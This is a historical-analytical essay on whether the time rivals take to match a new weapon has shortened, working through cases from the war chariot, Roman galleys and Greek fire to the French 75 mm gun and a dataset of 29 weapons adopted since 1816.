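# Has military technology come to spread faster? Catch-up times from the chariot to frontier AI

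## What a catch-up time is and why it is thought to have shortened

The diffusion of military technology is the spread of weapons, and of the skills needed to make and use them, from the state that first fields them to other states. A common view is that the first state's monopoly has shrunk from centuries in antiquity to a few years in the twentieth century. Some writers extend this trend to artificial intelligence (AI) and expect a lead there to last only months. Whether the trend exists depends on what one measures, and the scholars usually cited in support of it either measured different things or argued from theory.

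### Who makes the claim

The oldest part of the argument is that rival states' militaries become alike, which leaves open how fast this happens. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, held that competition pushes states to copy whatever works, until the weapons of the main contenders "look much the same all over the world". Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, quote the line as typical of their field. According to Biddle (2004), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas*, the reasoning is that second-rate practice harms states most in military affairs.

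Robert Gilpin came closer to a claim about time. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he wrote that a dominant state's military and economic techniques have historically tended to pass to others, who then use them against it. He added that British dominance outlasted American dominance partly because America's technological advantages reached its competitors so rapidly. But he was comparing two empires and gave no dates for any particular weapon.

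Later writers explained why the process should be speeding up. Joseph Nye wrote that in an age of globalisation technology "eventually spreads", which is compatible with almost any lag. Emily Goldman and Richard Andres argued more definitely that rivals can imitate computers and software faster than they could imitate industrial-era weapons, because the newer technologies need neither great capital nor a huge industrial base. Gilli and Gilli, who quote both, object that nobody had tested the proposition.

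### Three intervals

Testing whether military technology has come to spread faster requires specifying which interval is supposed to have shrunk. Catch-up time is the years or months between the leader first fielding a technology and the first rival, called the first follower, fielding a comparable one that it makes itself. Adoption lag is the time from a technology's first use by any state to its first use by a given state, whether that state made it or bought it. Spread time is the time from first use anywhere to use by half of all states.

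Catch-up time, adoption lag and spread time can change independently. By importing a weapon, a small country can cut its adoption lag to the time delivery takes, even if no rival has learned to build the weapon. If two great powers build a weapon five years apart and no other country can afford it, the catch-up time is five years but the spread time is indefinite.

The most quoted set of shrinking times is for how long military revolutions took, which differs from all of these measures. In *Cavalry to Computer*, a National Interest essay written after the 1991 Gulf War, the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich counted as many as ten "military revolutions" since the fourteenth century. He meant jumps in fighting power, often tenfold or more, that come when forces combine new technology with new ways of organising and operating. The change from wooden sailing ships to turbine-driven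 steel battleships took roughly half a century. Mechanised armies and carrier aviation took "a scant twenty years" between the world wars, and nuclear weapons, with their missiles and doctrine, took about fifteen.

These figures measure how long it takes to move from one whole way of fighting to the next, which can be slow even when followers catch up quickly. During the fifty-year naval revolution, for example, France launched a fast steam-powered ship of the line in 1851 and began building a fleet of seagoing ironclads later that decade. Britain responded quickly both times and took the lead.

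Krepinevich makes a separate claim about followers, that the advantages of a revolution are "increasingly short-lived". In his cases, English archers proved themselves at Crécy in 1346, but France failed to exploit the new infantry warfare until late in the fifteenth century. Other European armies needed at least a decade to compete with Napoleon's. By 1910 Germany could partly offset Britain's new battleship of 1906, and the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States learned Germany's armoured warfare of 1940 within a few years. Most of the fall in catch-up time across these cases comes before 1815. Krepinevich also writes that no single competitor has held a prolonged monopoly in the last two centuries, which seems to describe catch-up times that stayed short rather than kept falling.

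The case of 1940 also shows that a lead can be valuable even if it is short. British and French armoured forces roughly equalled Germany's in size and quality, but Germany was ahead in how it used them. That lead lasted only a few years, but in that time Germany defeated France in a six-week campaign.

### Six years, or four, or seventeen

Even under a single definition, the length of a catch-up time depends on the dates chosen as its start and end. The French 75 mm field gun is a convenient example because its dates are unusually well known.

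Before the French 75, a field gun jolted backwards at every shot and its crew had to aim again. The 75 had a hydro-pneumatic brake, which used fluid and compressed air to let the barrel slide back more than a metre and return while the carriage stood still. According to HistoryNet, a trained crew could fire 15 to 30 shells a minute, and the French army officially adopted the gun in 1898. Germany approved its own field gun with a recoil brake, the FK 96 n/A, in 1904 (Stevenson, 2018, *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*), which gives a lag of six years from adoption to adoption.

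Other starting and stopping points are just as defensible:

| Clock starts | German gun approved, 1904 | German re-equipment complete, end of 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1892: the patent behind the idea reaches the French artillery directorate | 12 years | 17 years |
| 1898: the French army adopts the gun | 6 years | 10 years |
| July 1899: France shows the gun in public | 5 years | 9 years |

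Osprey Publishing's *What made the 75 mm gun so revolutionary* starts instead from the gun's demonstration in battle, which it places in China in 1901, and dates the German reply to 1905, four years later. (A demonstration, here and in other cases, is the test, battle or product launch that shows outsiders that a technology works.) Defining the technology more loosely also gives four years. The German army's first weapon with a recoil brake was a heavy howitzer, the schwere Feldhaubitze 02, and if its model number gives the year, Germany had recoil brakes in service by 1902.

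Equal quality is a harder standard to meet. The German gun reused an older barrel, and Stevenson puts its rate of fire at perhaps half that of the 75. The French General Staff nevertheless called the two comparable, while other French experts thought their own gun was still faster and more accurate. If catching up requires an equal rate of fire, Germany had not done so by 1914. By number of guns, Germany did catch up. France had cut its batteries from six guns to four and fielded 92 guns per army corps, while Germany kept the larger battery and soon had 144. *Predicting Military Innovation*, a RAND report by Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), suggests a further standard, which is whether a state can use the hardware well, since it may lack the necessary training, command and support.

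Germany needed those six years even though the idea was German. Konrad Haussner, an engineer at the arms firm Krupp, had worked out that a longer recoil would make a hydraulic brake practical, but his superiors dismissed the idea. He took out patents in Germany and France but neglected to pay the French fees, and French military intelligence noticed the design. French officers then spent years developing it into a working gun. They paid for the work from a clandestine fund, ran parallel projects that they hoped would mislead German spies, and delayed deployment until Germany had committed itself to a new Krupp gun without a recoil brake, at a cost of 140 million marks. After that, Germany was spending its money on warships, and the War Ministry was slow to admit that the French gun was better. Wilhelm II insisted on a recoil brake only after the 75 had proved itself in China, and his engineers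 still had to find their own solution.

Countries that bought their guns were delayed for other reasons. Belgium had a large arms industry, but its field batteries still used older guns in 1908, ten years after the French adoption, and it then turned to Krupp. The United States bought guns from Krupp's German competitor Ehrhardt but, according to Osprey, could not develop a practical one of its own in time for the First World War. Its adoption lag was therefore fairly short, but after nearly twenty years it had still not caught up in developing its own gun.

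### Four supposed causes

The first explanation for faster catch-up is trade. By 1906 Krupp, Ehrhardt and three French firms had recoil-absorbing guns for export, which they sold from Scandinavia to the Balkans. Sales of finished weapons directly shorten adoption lags, but they shorten catch-up time only if the buyer can take the weapon apart and reproduce it, or if components, machine tools and engineers also cross borders. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticizes Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, and points out that governments use export controls to stop firms and third countries from willingly passing technology on. It argues that anti-proliferation treaties exist for a similar reason, because technical barriers are not high enough by themselves.

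Published science should help followers catch up, because they can start from the leader's results and skip the approaches that failed. Haussner's patent helped in this way, although the beneficiary was the future leader. But publications rarely contain everything, because much of what a weapons maker knows is tacit knowledge, the skill of experienced people and organisations that blueprints do not convey. The defence website War on the Rocks quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "What cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". More open science therefore need not shorten lags if the tacit share of the work has grown faster, as Gilli and Gilli argue it has for advanced weapons.

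The argument most specific to the present is that military technology spreads faster when it comes from dual-use industry, which makes civilian products that also have military uses. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* argues that software and computing need little capital, that commercial markets innovate faster than defence ministries, and that foreign investment carries expertise into the countries that receive it. Montgomery's *Double or Nothing?* (2020) counts AI, 3D printing and advanced communications among dual-use technologies. But Krepinevich traces early cannon to the methods of bell founders, and much of nineteenth-century land warfare to the railway and the telegraph, so civilian origins alone cannot explain a recent acceleration. One would also have to show that weapons now depend more on civilian industry than they did then, or that civilian industry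 itself has spread more widely.

Intelligence services are the fourth candidate, and they have prompted the most dramatic predictions. Richard Clarke, a former US official, feared that China could steal all of America's research and development. Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, spoke of "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". An opinion piece in The Washington Post cites both warnings and disputes them, and neither measures a catch-up time. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives espionage a smaller role. It attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing at home combined with foreign technology, both bought and stolen. On that reading, theft is most useful to a country that can already build weapons. The artillery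 case suggests a further limit. French intelligence quickly detected that Germany was re-equipping, but knowing that a rival has a recoil brake does not mean knowing how to make one.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* finds that countries adopted new technologies in waves, and faster when power was less concentrated among states. It covers twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. If trade, science, civilian industry and spying have all grown more or less steadily, lags should have fallen steadily too, rather than in waves. Milner and Solstad conclude that leaders who fear falling behind are more willing to override domestic interests that resist new technology. Their data cover general technologies rather than weapons, and adoption rather than home manufacture, so they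 provide little direct evidence about catch-up times. Still, a short lag in a decade of international tension may be due more to that tension than to a long-term trend.

### Three traps

Suppose that rivals matched four weapons first fielded in 1950 after 2, 6, 12 and 20 years, an average lag of ten years. Suppose also that four weapons fielded in 2016 will take exactly as long to match. By 2026 rivals have matched only two of them, after 2 and 6 years, and a researcher who averages the completed cases gets four years. The lag seems to have more than halved, although rivals are no faster than before. Such averages leave out unfinished cases, the technologies that no rival has yet matched, which are bound to be most common among recent weapons. Researchers can correct for this by counting those cases as "more than ten years", which statisticians call censored data. The result can still depend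 heavily on how a single case is classified. The United States commissioned the F-22 stealth fighter in 2005 and China its J-20 in 2017, so the case is either a lag of twelve years or, if one agrees with Gilli and Gilli that the J-20 was not comparable, an unfinished one.

A long lag may also mean that a state was not trying to acquire the technology. Krepinevich writes that major powers that can afford a technology and understand it have it "if they want it". Between the wars, Germany concentrated on mechanised land warfare, Japan on naval aviation and amphibious landings, and Britain on strategic bombing and air defence. Only the United States could afford to compete in almost every area. A German lag in aircraft carriers would therefore mostly reflect German priorities. States can also respond to a new weapon by developing a countermeasure, finding an ally or trying to ban it. In 1898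 Russia's war minister, facing a bill of 130 million roubles for new artillery, proposed that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree to put off buying it for ten years. If they had agreed, both would have shown a long lag for reasons unrelated to their engineering ability.

The apparent trend may also depend on which cases people remember. Historians write about close races, so a weapon that others ignored for forty years, or tried to copy and gave up on, seldom appears in a list of examples. E-International Relations notes that only a handful of military innovations spread both quickly and widely. If the examples for recent centuries are mostly famous races while those for antiquity are whatever survived in the sources, the lags will seem to shorten even if typical weapons spread no faster than before. A fairer test starts from a list of weapons chosen without regard to how quickly anyone copied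 them, which is why a dataset of 29 arms since 1816 is useful.

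## War chariots, Roman galleys and Greek fire

The supposed trend starts with catch-up times of centuries, which come from weapons such as the war chariot, a light vehicle with two spoked wheels and a team of horses. The chariot took roughly 800 years to spread from the Ural steppe to China, but the people at the two ends were not rivals and probably did not know of each other. Among ancient states that did fight one another, some copied a weapon within a few years, while others failed to for centuries.

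### The chariot crosses Eurasia

Until about 2000 BC, people in western Eurasia mostly moved goods in heavy, ox-drawn wagons with solid wheels. *Chariots in the Eurasian Steppe* (Lindner, 2020) examines the earliest signs of faster vehicles, which come from graves of the Sintashta-Petrovka culture between the southern Urals and northern Kazakhstan. One grave, at the Kamennyj Ambar-5 cemetery, held horse skulls, a bridle and two parallel pits for wheels, but no chariot. The mourners may have taken it away.

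Radiocarbon in human bone puts this grave between 1970 and 1770 BC. The range is wide because the curve that converts radiocarbon readings into calendar years is nearly flat for this period, so bones of different ages give the same reading. The styles of pots and bridle parts suggest the order in which people dug the graves, and Lindner used Bayesian statistics to combine that order with the radiocarbon readings. This narrows the range to 1950 to 1880 BC, or 1950 to 1820 BC if one assumes less about the order.

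The oldest Near Eastern pictures of spoked wheels, on seals from Kültepe in central Anatolia, date from about 1900 BC. The chariot could have spread from the steppe to the Near East if the grave dates from the early end of its wide range, or in the opposite direction if it dates from the late end. Lindner concludes that the steppe had chariots no later than Anatolia did. Other graves with imprints of spoked wheels and older styles of pottery suggest to him that chariot building began before 2000 BC. Other scholars think the chariot developed from the solid-wheeled war wagons of Mesopotamia, and scholars still dispute whether the steppe people could build a working chariot at all. The chariot's first lag, from the steppe to the Near East, may therefore be a century, zero or negative.

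Newer dates indicate that bridle parts of about 1650 BC found at Mycenae in Greece derive from similar pieces from the Volga and the Urals. Archaeologists once thought the steppe pieces were modelled on the Greek ones.

The dates for Egypt and China are firmer:

| Region | Early evidence | Approximate date | Years after 2000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Urals | Graves with wheel pits and bridles | 2000 BC or a little later | 0 |
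| Central Anatolia | Pictures on seals | 1900 BC | 100, possibly none |
| Egypt | Royal inscriptions and reliefs | 1550 BC | 450 |
| China | Chariot burials at Anyang, the late Shang capital | 1200 BC | 800 |

An error of fifty years hardly affects the last two rows. But they are adoption lags, so they do not measure how long it took to copy a chariot after seeing one. Anyang lies more than 4,000 kilometres from the Urals, and carvings of light two-horse chariots on standing stones in Mongolia suggest that the idea reached China through the peoples in between. Gunpowder later spread in a similar way from China, where a manual of 1044 gives recipes for it, to Europe, where scholars knew of it by the 1260s.

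Evidence from Egypt suggests that chariots could be copied quickly. Around 1550 BC the kings of Thebes were fighting the Hyksos, rulers of foreign origin who held the Nile delta. The Theban king Kamose boasted in an inscription of taking Hyksos chariot teams, and an officer of his successor, Ahmose, recorded that he had followed the king's chariot on foot. In the written evidence, the two sides' chariots appear within a generation of each other. The Hyksos may have had theirs for decades before anyone wrote about them, so the true lag could be longer, but it was probably far shorter than 450 years.

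### What predicted better weapons before industry

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) looked for the causes of such patterns across almost 10,000 years. They chose 35 areas of about 100 by 100 kilometres, from Latium and Upper Egypt to Hawaii. For each area, they listed every polity (an independent political unit, from a village to an empire) that held it at the turn of each century, which gave 373 polities. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each polity had, in six groups: metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. They then combined these records into one score. A technology counted as present only if the society used it on a significant scale, regardless of whether it had invented or adopted it.

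The researchers then tried to predict each area's score from conditions a century earlier. The best predictor was the area's own earlier score. Among the others, the spread of iron and cavalry had the largest effect, followed by world population, a language related to those of well-armed polities, and closeness to the Silk Routes, the overland trade network between eastern and western Eurasia. Farm productivity had a small effect that did not hold in every check. The full model accounts for 96 per cent of the variation, or 72 per cent without the terms for an area's own past and its linguistic relatives.

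A polity's population, territory and administrative sophistication made no detectable difference, and neither did simple nearness to other well-armed areas. Arabia in the early first millennium AD had no large states, yet it took up much of the Eurasian set of weapons around AD 300, as trade drew it closer to Rome and Persia. These results suggest that the spread of ancient weapons depended more on contact with societies that had them than on how hard they were to make. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, large, well-organised states would probably have got them first.

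This is not proof, and Turchin and colleagues call their causal reading provisional. World population rose over most of the period, so it may stand in for something else that rose with it. Closeness to the Silk Routes is itself a measure of distance, and it is based on a map of routes that did not exist for part of the period.

One theory they tested holds that technology grows at a rate dT/dt = kNT, where T is the existing stock of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. More people means more inventors, and more technology gives them more to build on, so inventions arrive faster and faster. This theory could also mislead anyone looking for a trend in catch-up times, because rivals could still take just as long to copy each invention.

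The study also cannot measure catch-up times directly, because its data are in 100-year steps and do not separate invention from copying or conquest. Turchin and colleagues write that innovations spread relatively rapidly in a network of connected societies, by which they mean "on the time scale of centuries". A society that matched the new weapon of a neighbour it was fighting after three years could have the same scores as a follower elsewhere that took sixty.

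### Rome copies a fleet

A much faster catch-up took place during the First Punic War, which Rome and Carthage fought over Sicily from 264 to 241 BC. According to the Greek historian Polybius, who wrote about a century later, Rome had no warships at the start and crossed to Sicily in vessels borrowed from its allies. During the crossing, a Carthaginian warship charged too eagerly and ran aground, and the Romans captured it. In 261 they used it as the model for 100 quinqueremes, the heavy oared warships of the time, and also built 20 lighter triremes. While the shipwrights worked, the future crews practised rowing on benches on dry land. Davies (2024) notes in *Reassessing Polybius' account of the Battle of Aegates (241 BCE)* that Pliny, a later Roman writer, put the time from felling the trees to finishing the ships at 60 days.

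Rome caught up about three years after the ship was stranded, or a few months after deciding to build. Its adoption lag was 138 years if counted from the first quinquereme, which the Greek city of Syracuse launched in 399 BC. We can learn little about shipbuilding from most of that period, because Rome had fought its wars in Italy and had little need of a battle fleet.

The new ships were also poor copies. According to Polybius, they were badly fitted out and hard to manoeuvre. The Romans made up for this with the corvus, a boarding bridge 36 feet long with an iron spike at the end, which they dropped onto an enemy deck so that soldiers could cross. At Mylae in 260, the first large battle, the Carthaginians lost 50 of their 130 ships. The historian H. T. Wallinga argued that Rome needed the bridge until it could build ships as good as Carthage's, which he thought it first did with the last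 fleet of the war. Rome built that fleet, of 200 quinqueremes, in 243 and 242. *The landscape of the naval battle at the Egadi Islands (241 B.C.)* (Tusa and Royal, 2012) notes that its model was another captured ship, a fast one belonging to a blockade runner called Hannibal the Rhodian. If Wallinga is right, Rome needed another eighteen years to match the quality of Carthage's ships after matching their number within months.

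Historians disagree about how much of the copying story to believe. W. E. Heitland thought in 1909 that a boastful tradition had distorted it, while Adrian Goldsworthy sees no good reason to reject it. Davies doubts that the Romans were ignorant of quinqueremes, since their Syracusan allies had used them for over a century. *The History of Old Rome*, published online by Ellopos, agrees that Syracuse could have helped, but suggests that Roman statesmen did not want to defend Italy with a foreign fleet. It also plays down the advance to quinqueremes, comparing it to a modern state moving from building frigates to building ships of the line.

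Goldsworthy suggests that Rome may have copied a way of building ships rather than a design. A wreck found off Marsala in Sicily, probably from the time of the war, carries painted Punic letters and shipwrights' marks, which suggest that its builders put it together from prefabricated parts. A captured ship with such marks would have largely shown the Romans how to assemble one. But some archaeologists dispute that the wreck was a warship.

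Better evidence comes from the Egadi Islands, west of Sicily, where the last battle of the war took place in 241. Since 2004, divers and survey ships have found more than two dozen bronze rams from the bows of warships there. Founders cast each ram to fit one ship, so its size shows roughly how large the ship was. *The Battle of the Aegates Islands, 241 BC* (Tusa, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes 23 of the rams, all 84 to 100 centimetres long and apparently from one class of ship. These rams look too small for quinqueremes. One Egadi ram weighs 168 kilograms, while a ram found off Athlit in Israel, probably from a quinquereme or the next class down, weighs 465.

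So Polybius may have exaggerated the size of the ships. Davies suggests that the storm may instead have sunk the smaller ships, that the victors may have towed away the larger ones, or that bigger rams may still lie on the seabed. Scholars disagree about how a quinquereme's rowers sat, so it is hard to say whether Rome had built a comparable one. The finds date from twenty years after the first Roman fleet, so historians cannot use them to test the story of 261 directly. They do support the broader claim that Rome copied Carthage. Tusa and colleagues describe both sides' rams as variations on a Punic pattern and conclude that the two fleets were by then of the same design.

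Rome was not unusual in how fast it built galleys. The conference paper *Reassessing Polybius on Naval Power in the First Punic War* defends the large fleets in Polybius, which earlier historians had cut down as implausible. It finds that Rome built in short bursts, in 261, 257, 255, 250 and 243 BC. Sparta replaced lost galleys in the same way after defeats in 410 and 406 BC, as did the Ottomans after the Battle of Lepanto in 1571. A state with timber, money and carpenters could evidently build galleys quickly if it had a pattern to follow. Of the four supposed causes of faster catch-up, the Roman case best fits ordinary civilian industry, helped by the lucky capture of a ship that Rome could copy without needing spies.

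The same paper concludes that a victory at sea gave the winner only a short time to exploit it, because either side could soon replace its losses. The battle of 241 decided the war because Carthage was exhausted and could no longer supply its army in Sicily.

### Greek fire

The opposite case is Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed from a metal tube called a siphon. The Byzantine chronicler Theophanes credits the invention to Kallinikos, a refugee from Arab-ruled Syria, and reports that the imperial fleet used it against the Arabs attacking Constantinople in the 670s. It helped defeat another Arab siege in 717 and 718 and a raid by the Rus, from what are now Ukraine and Russia, in 941.

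The Byzantine emperors treated Greek fire as a state secret. Around 950, Constantine VII wrote a handbook of government advising his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it. The son was to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great on condition that only Christians made it, and only in the imperial city.

Byzantium's rivals had parts of the weapon much earlier. Armies in the Near East had long used petroleum to start fires, and by the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Iraq, had special troops who threw burning naphtha. In 812 the Bulgars captured 36 siphons and a supply of the liquid, according to Theophanes, but no surviving source describes them using either. The first good sign that a rival had matched the weapon comes from the Arab sack of Thessalonica in 904. John Kaminiates, who lived through it, wrote that the attackers shot fire through tubes at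 the defenders on the walls.

If that was the same weapon, the catch-up time was about 230 years. If it was something cruder, no rival had caught up by the time the Byzantines stopped using Greek fire, apparently before the crusaders took Constantinople in 1204. Chinese engineers had a petroleum flamethrower with its own pump by 1044, but China was not a rival of Byzantium, and it is unclear whether the idea came from the west.

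A likely reason for this delay is that the weapon was hard to learn from a captured specimen. A shipwright can measure a stranded galley and see how its timbers fit together, but someone who captured a siphon could not tell from it what went into the liquid, how hot it had to be or how the crew kept it under pressure without burning their own ship. Historians still do not know the recipe, though most think that its base was crude oil. The Bulgars had the apparatus and the fuel but perhaps nobody who could work them, an early case of the problem of tacit knowledge. Distance cannot explain the delay, because Byzantium and the caliphate shared a long frontier, across which they traded, fought and exchanged envoys and prisoners. The Arabs also had petroleum, which seeps from the ground in Iraq.

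Theft and purchase did not solve that problem for two centuries, whereas Byzantium may have first acquired the weapon through the migration of one expert. Even so, this very long lead helped Byzantium less than its length suggests. Greek fire had a short range and worked best in calm water. It helped to save the capital, but Byzantium lost Crete and most of Sicily to Arab forces during the ninth century, while it still had a monopoly on the weapon or something close to it.

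### Distance and difficulty

A weapon can take centuries to spread because people live too far away to see it or meet anyone who can make it, or because it is too hard to make even after they have seen it. Distance probably explains most of the chariot's 800-year delay in reaching China, since the Egyptians seem to have copied it fairly quickly. The 230-year lag for Greek fire came mostly from the difficulty of making it, which secrecy increased.

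Modern examples hardly ever involve distance in this sense. French and German officers in the 1890s followed each other's artillery closely, so comparing the chariot with the French 75 mm gun means comparing a migration across a continent with an engineering project. It is fairer to compare rivals who were in contact in both periods. Rome took between three and about twenty years to match Carthage's galleys, depending on the standard, and Germany took six to ten years to match the French gun. On that comparison, catching up became little or no faster over more than two thousand years, whereas with Greek fire as the ancient example, catch-up times appear to have fallen enormously.

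Two ancient cases cannot show whether catch-up times fell or stayed the same. Writers recorded the Roman fleet because it appeared so fast and Greek fire because nobody else had it, so the two probably lie near opposite extremes. But they do show that ancient rivals did not always take centuries to copy each other's weapons.

Trade, travel and spying have plainly shortened the time that weapons take to cross the world, so a defender of the trend could object that setting distance aside removes what changed. This is a good argument about adoption lags and spread times, but a much weaker one for forecasting catch-up times, because contact can save only the time that people lose through not knowing about a weapon. Once great powers keep attachés and spies in each other's capitals, little of that time is left to save. A fall from 800 years to six that came from closing the distance therefore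 gives no reason to expect a further fall from six years to six months, which would require the copying itself to become easier.

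## Twenty-nine weapons since 1816

A test of the trend needs evidence on ordinary weapons as well as extreme cases like the Roman fleet and Greek fire. For the last two centuries, that evidence is fairly systematic. The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender, both at the University of Copenhagen, tried to find, for almost every state, the year it adopted each of 29 weapons. They describe the work in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (2025). Their dataset belongs to the Correlates of War, an academic project that publishes data on wars, alliances and national resources. It is good evidence on adoption lags and spread times but contains only scattered information about catch-up times, and the paper does not test whether any of the three has fallen.

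### What counts as adoption

The list has seven small arms, from the flintlock musket to the assault rifle, two types of machine gun, five advances in artillery, five generations of tank, seven of combat aircraft, two of attack helicopter, and the armed drone. Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources, including declassified government reports on foreign armies, the sales registers of arms makers such as Krupp and Colt, and newspaper articles about arms deals. Their data cover 5,320 pairs of a state and a weapon. For 95.5 per cent of the pairs, they know the year of adoption, or know that the state adopted the weapon before the period covered or had not adopted it by 2023. For the rest they have only a range of years, usually spanning less than five.

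In their coding, a state adopts a weapon in the first year that its armed forces or other branches of government have it as part of their equipment. Prototypes and makers' samples do not count. For each state and year, a weapon is not yet in use, in use, or superseded by a better one of the same kind. In France, for example, breech-loading artillery is in use from 1877 to 1897 and superseded from 1898, when the army adopted the 75 mm gun.

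This coding ignores where a weapon came from. A state that buys its guns from Krupp counts as an adopter, just like a state that designs its own. We can therefore use the dataset to measure a catch-up time only where other sources show that the follower made the weapon itself, as Germany did after the French 75.

It also does not measure quantity, because sources from before the twentieth century rarely give numbers. Hariri and Wingender argue that this matters little, since an army that starts to replace a weapon usually finishes quickly. Russia adopted the Mosin-Nagant rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years, enough for all its soldiers. The argument is convincing for rifles, but less so for tanks and jets, which a state may own in small numbers for decades.

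Hariri and Wingender's data omit many of the weapons people associate with arms races. They left out warships because landlocked countries have no use for them, and nuclear weapons because they wanted only conventional arms. They left out ballistic missiles because they first collected the data to study how governments repress their own populations, which rarely involves missiles. Missile defences, radar, military organisation and doctrine are missing too. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) presents a later version that covers 31 technologies in eight categories and includes ballistic missiles.

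Hariri and Wingender chose their list partly by how widely weapons had spread. They met repeatedly with experts on military history, and they included an improvement on an existing type of weapon only if it was substantially better by some objective measure, such as range or rate of fire, and had proved superior in widespread use. An improved rifle that only one army ever carried could not qualify. They seem to have applied this rule less strictly to recent weapons, since the list includes the stealth fighter, which few states have. If so, the list is slightly biased against finding acceleration, because its older weapons are all successes and its newest ones may not be. We also cannot use the list to estimate how often new weapons fail to spread at all.

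### The breech-loading rifle

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most soldiers loaded their weapons through the muzzle, which was slow and hard to do lying down. A breech-loader takes its cartridge at the rear of the barrel. It let a soldier fire three to five times as fast and reload while lying flat, where he was harder to hit. The first practical model was the Dreyse needle gun, invented in Prussia in the late 1830s. The Prussian army nominally accepted it in 1841 and began issuing it to soldiers in 1848.

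According to Hariri and Wingender, only a few of Prussia's allies adopted breech-loaders over the next sixteen years, before Prussia used them to defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Nearly all of the spread happened between 1864 and 1870, by which time only a few states still lacked them. The spread time was therefore between 16 and 22 years counting from 1848, or between 23 and 29 counting from 1841.

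The obvious reading is that other armies waited for a demonstration and then moved fast, but they may instead have been waiting for a better rifle than Prussia's. *Military Rifles in the Age of Transition* (1997), a website for collectors, dates the first dependable metallic cartridge case to 1865 and says it finally gave military breech-loaders a practical seal. The new cartridge and the Prussian victories came within about a year of each other, so a yearly record of adoptions cannot separate their effects, and probably both mattered.

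On either explanation, the lag of roughly twenty years is weak evidence of how hard the rifle was to copy. Once other states wanted breech-loaders, most had some within a few years, though many presumably bought them. Byzantium's enemies, by contrast, had good reason to want Greek fire but could not make it.

Prussia also gained the most from its lead shortly before losing it. It had the rifle for well over a decade before the weapon mattered much, and the rifle's value became clear in two wars near the end of that period. Those victories helped persuade everyone else to catch up.

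### Are the later curves steeper?

The share of states that have adopted a weapon usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few states adopt it early, most of the others follow in quick succession, and the rest come late. Hariri and Wingender draw such curves for five weapons: the breech-loading rifle, the field gun with a recoil brake (1898), the early tank (1916), the first jet fighter (1944) and the armed drone (1995).

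The later curves do not obviously rise sooner or more steeply than the earlier ones, as they should if weapons had come to spread faster. Hariri and Wingender call the rifle's curve quite steep and say the other four look similar. The rifle, the oldest of the five, is the only one that has reached every state within fifty years of its first adoption, although the drone has about two decades left in which to do so.

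This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a rifle is far cheaper than a tank or a jet. Hariri and Wingender note that some countries, especially small ones, chose to do without the expensive weapons and relied on allies or remoteness for security. So a curve that levels off below 100 per cent may reflect what small states can afford, and it does not show how quickly a rich rival can respond.

The set of states also differs between curves. To stop new countries from distorting the shares, Hariri and Wingender include only states that existed throughout the fifty years after a weapon's first adoption. For the jet fighter, this excludes every country that became independent after 1944, including most of Africa. Those countries were mostly poor, so the jet's curve probably rises faster than it would if it included them.

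### What makes a state adopt sooner

The dataset is more informative about why some states adopt a weapon before others. Hariri and Wingender estimate the equation

lag(i, j) = a(i) + b(j) − c·X(i, j) + error

where lag(i, j) is the number of years that state i took to adopt weapon j, counted from the weapon's first adoption anywhere. The term a(i) is a constant for each state, which captures whatever makes it generally quick or slow. The term b(j) is a constant for each weapon, which captures whatever makes that weapon generally quick or slow to spread, such as its price. X(i, j) stands for five conditions that are either true or false of a state when the weapon appears, and c gives the number of years by which each condition brings adoption forward.

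The five conditions are as follows:

- The state fought an interstate war within ten years of the weapon's introduction.
- A neighbouring state adopted the weapon within those ten years.
- The state's material capabilities were above the world median. This is an index of population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending.
- Its income per head was above the median.
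- It was a democracy.

The researchers tested each condition separately, then all five together, and finally all five with the state constants a(i) added. The table gives estimates of how many years sooner adoption came, and "n.s." marks those that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Condition | Alone | All five together | All five, with state constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 4.67 | 2.80 | 2.49 |
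| Neighbour adopted | 7.01 | 3.86 | 3.20 |
| Material capabilities | 7.31 | 4.68 | 1.09 (n.s.) |
| Income per head | 6.31 | 4.45 | −0.34 (n.s.) |
| Democracy | 4.45 | 1.28 (n.s.) | −0.19 (n.s.) |

Democracy makes no clear difference once the equation includes the other conditions, probably because democracies tended to be rich and close to the leading arms producers of Western Europe. Wealth and material capabilities stop making a clear difference only in the last column, which adds a constant for each state and so in effect compares a state with itself at different times. Britain was above the median in both for almost the whole period, so comparing it with itself cannot show how they affected its adoption of weapons. War and a neighbour's adoption change from one weapon to the next, and they still bring adoption forward by two and a half and three years respectively.

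Hariri and Wingender conclude that war and the threat from a better-armed neighbour are the main drivers of adoption in the short run. This is plausible, but the figures are correlations. A government that plans a war may buy new weapons first, in which case the war did not cause the purchase. Neighbours may adopt a weapon at about the same time because they share an ally or a supplier.

None of the five conditions directly measures trade, published science, dual-use industry or espionage, the four supposed causes of faster catch-up. The two that hold up best both concern fear of other states. This fits Milner and Solstad's argument that such fear makes leaders more willing to overrule people whose money and skills are tied to an older technology. They quote Stalin's 1931 warning that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten. Their outcome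 variable is the yearly growth in units per person of technologies such as telephones or tractors, so it describes how fast a technology's use grows, not how late the technology first arrives.

### Why the equation cannot detect a trend

The equation can't test whether weapons came to spread faster, because it includes a constant b(j) for each weapon. Every weapon has a single date of first adoption, so these constants absorb whatever changed between one weapon and the next, including cheaper shipping, more open science and better spying. Hariri and Wingender say that the constants also control for time.

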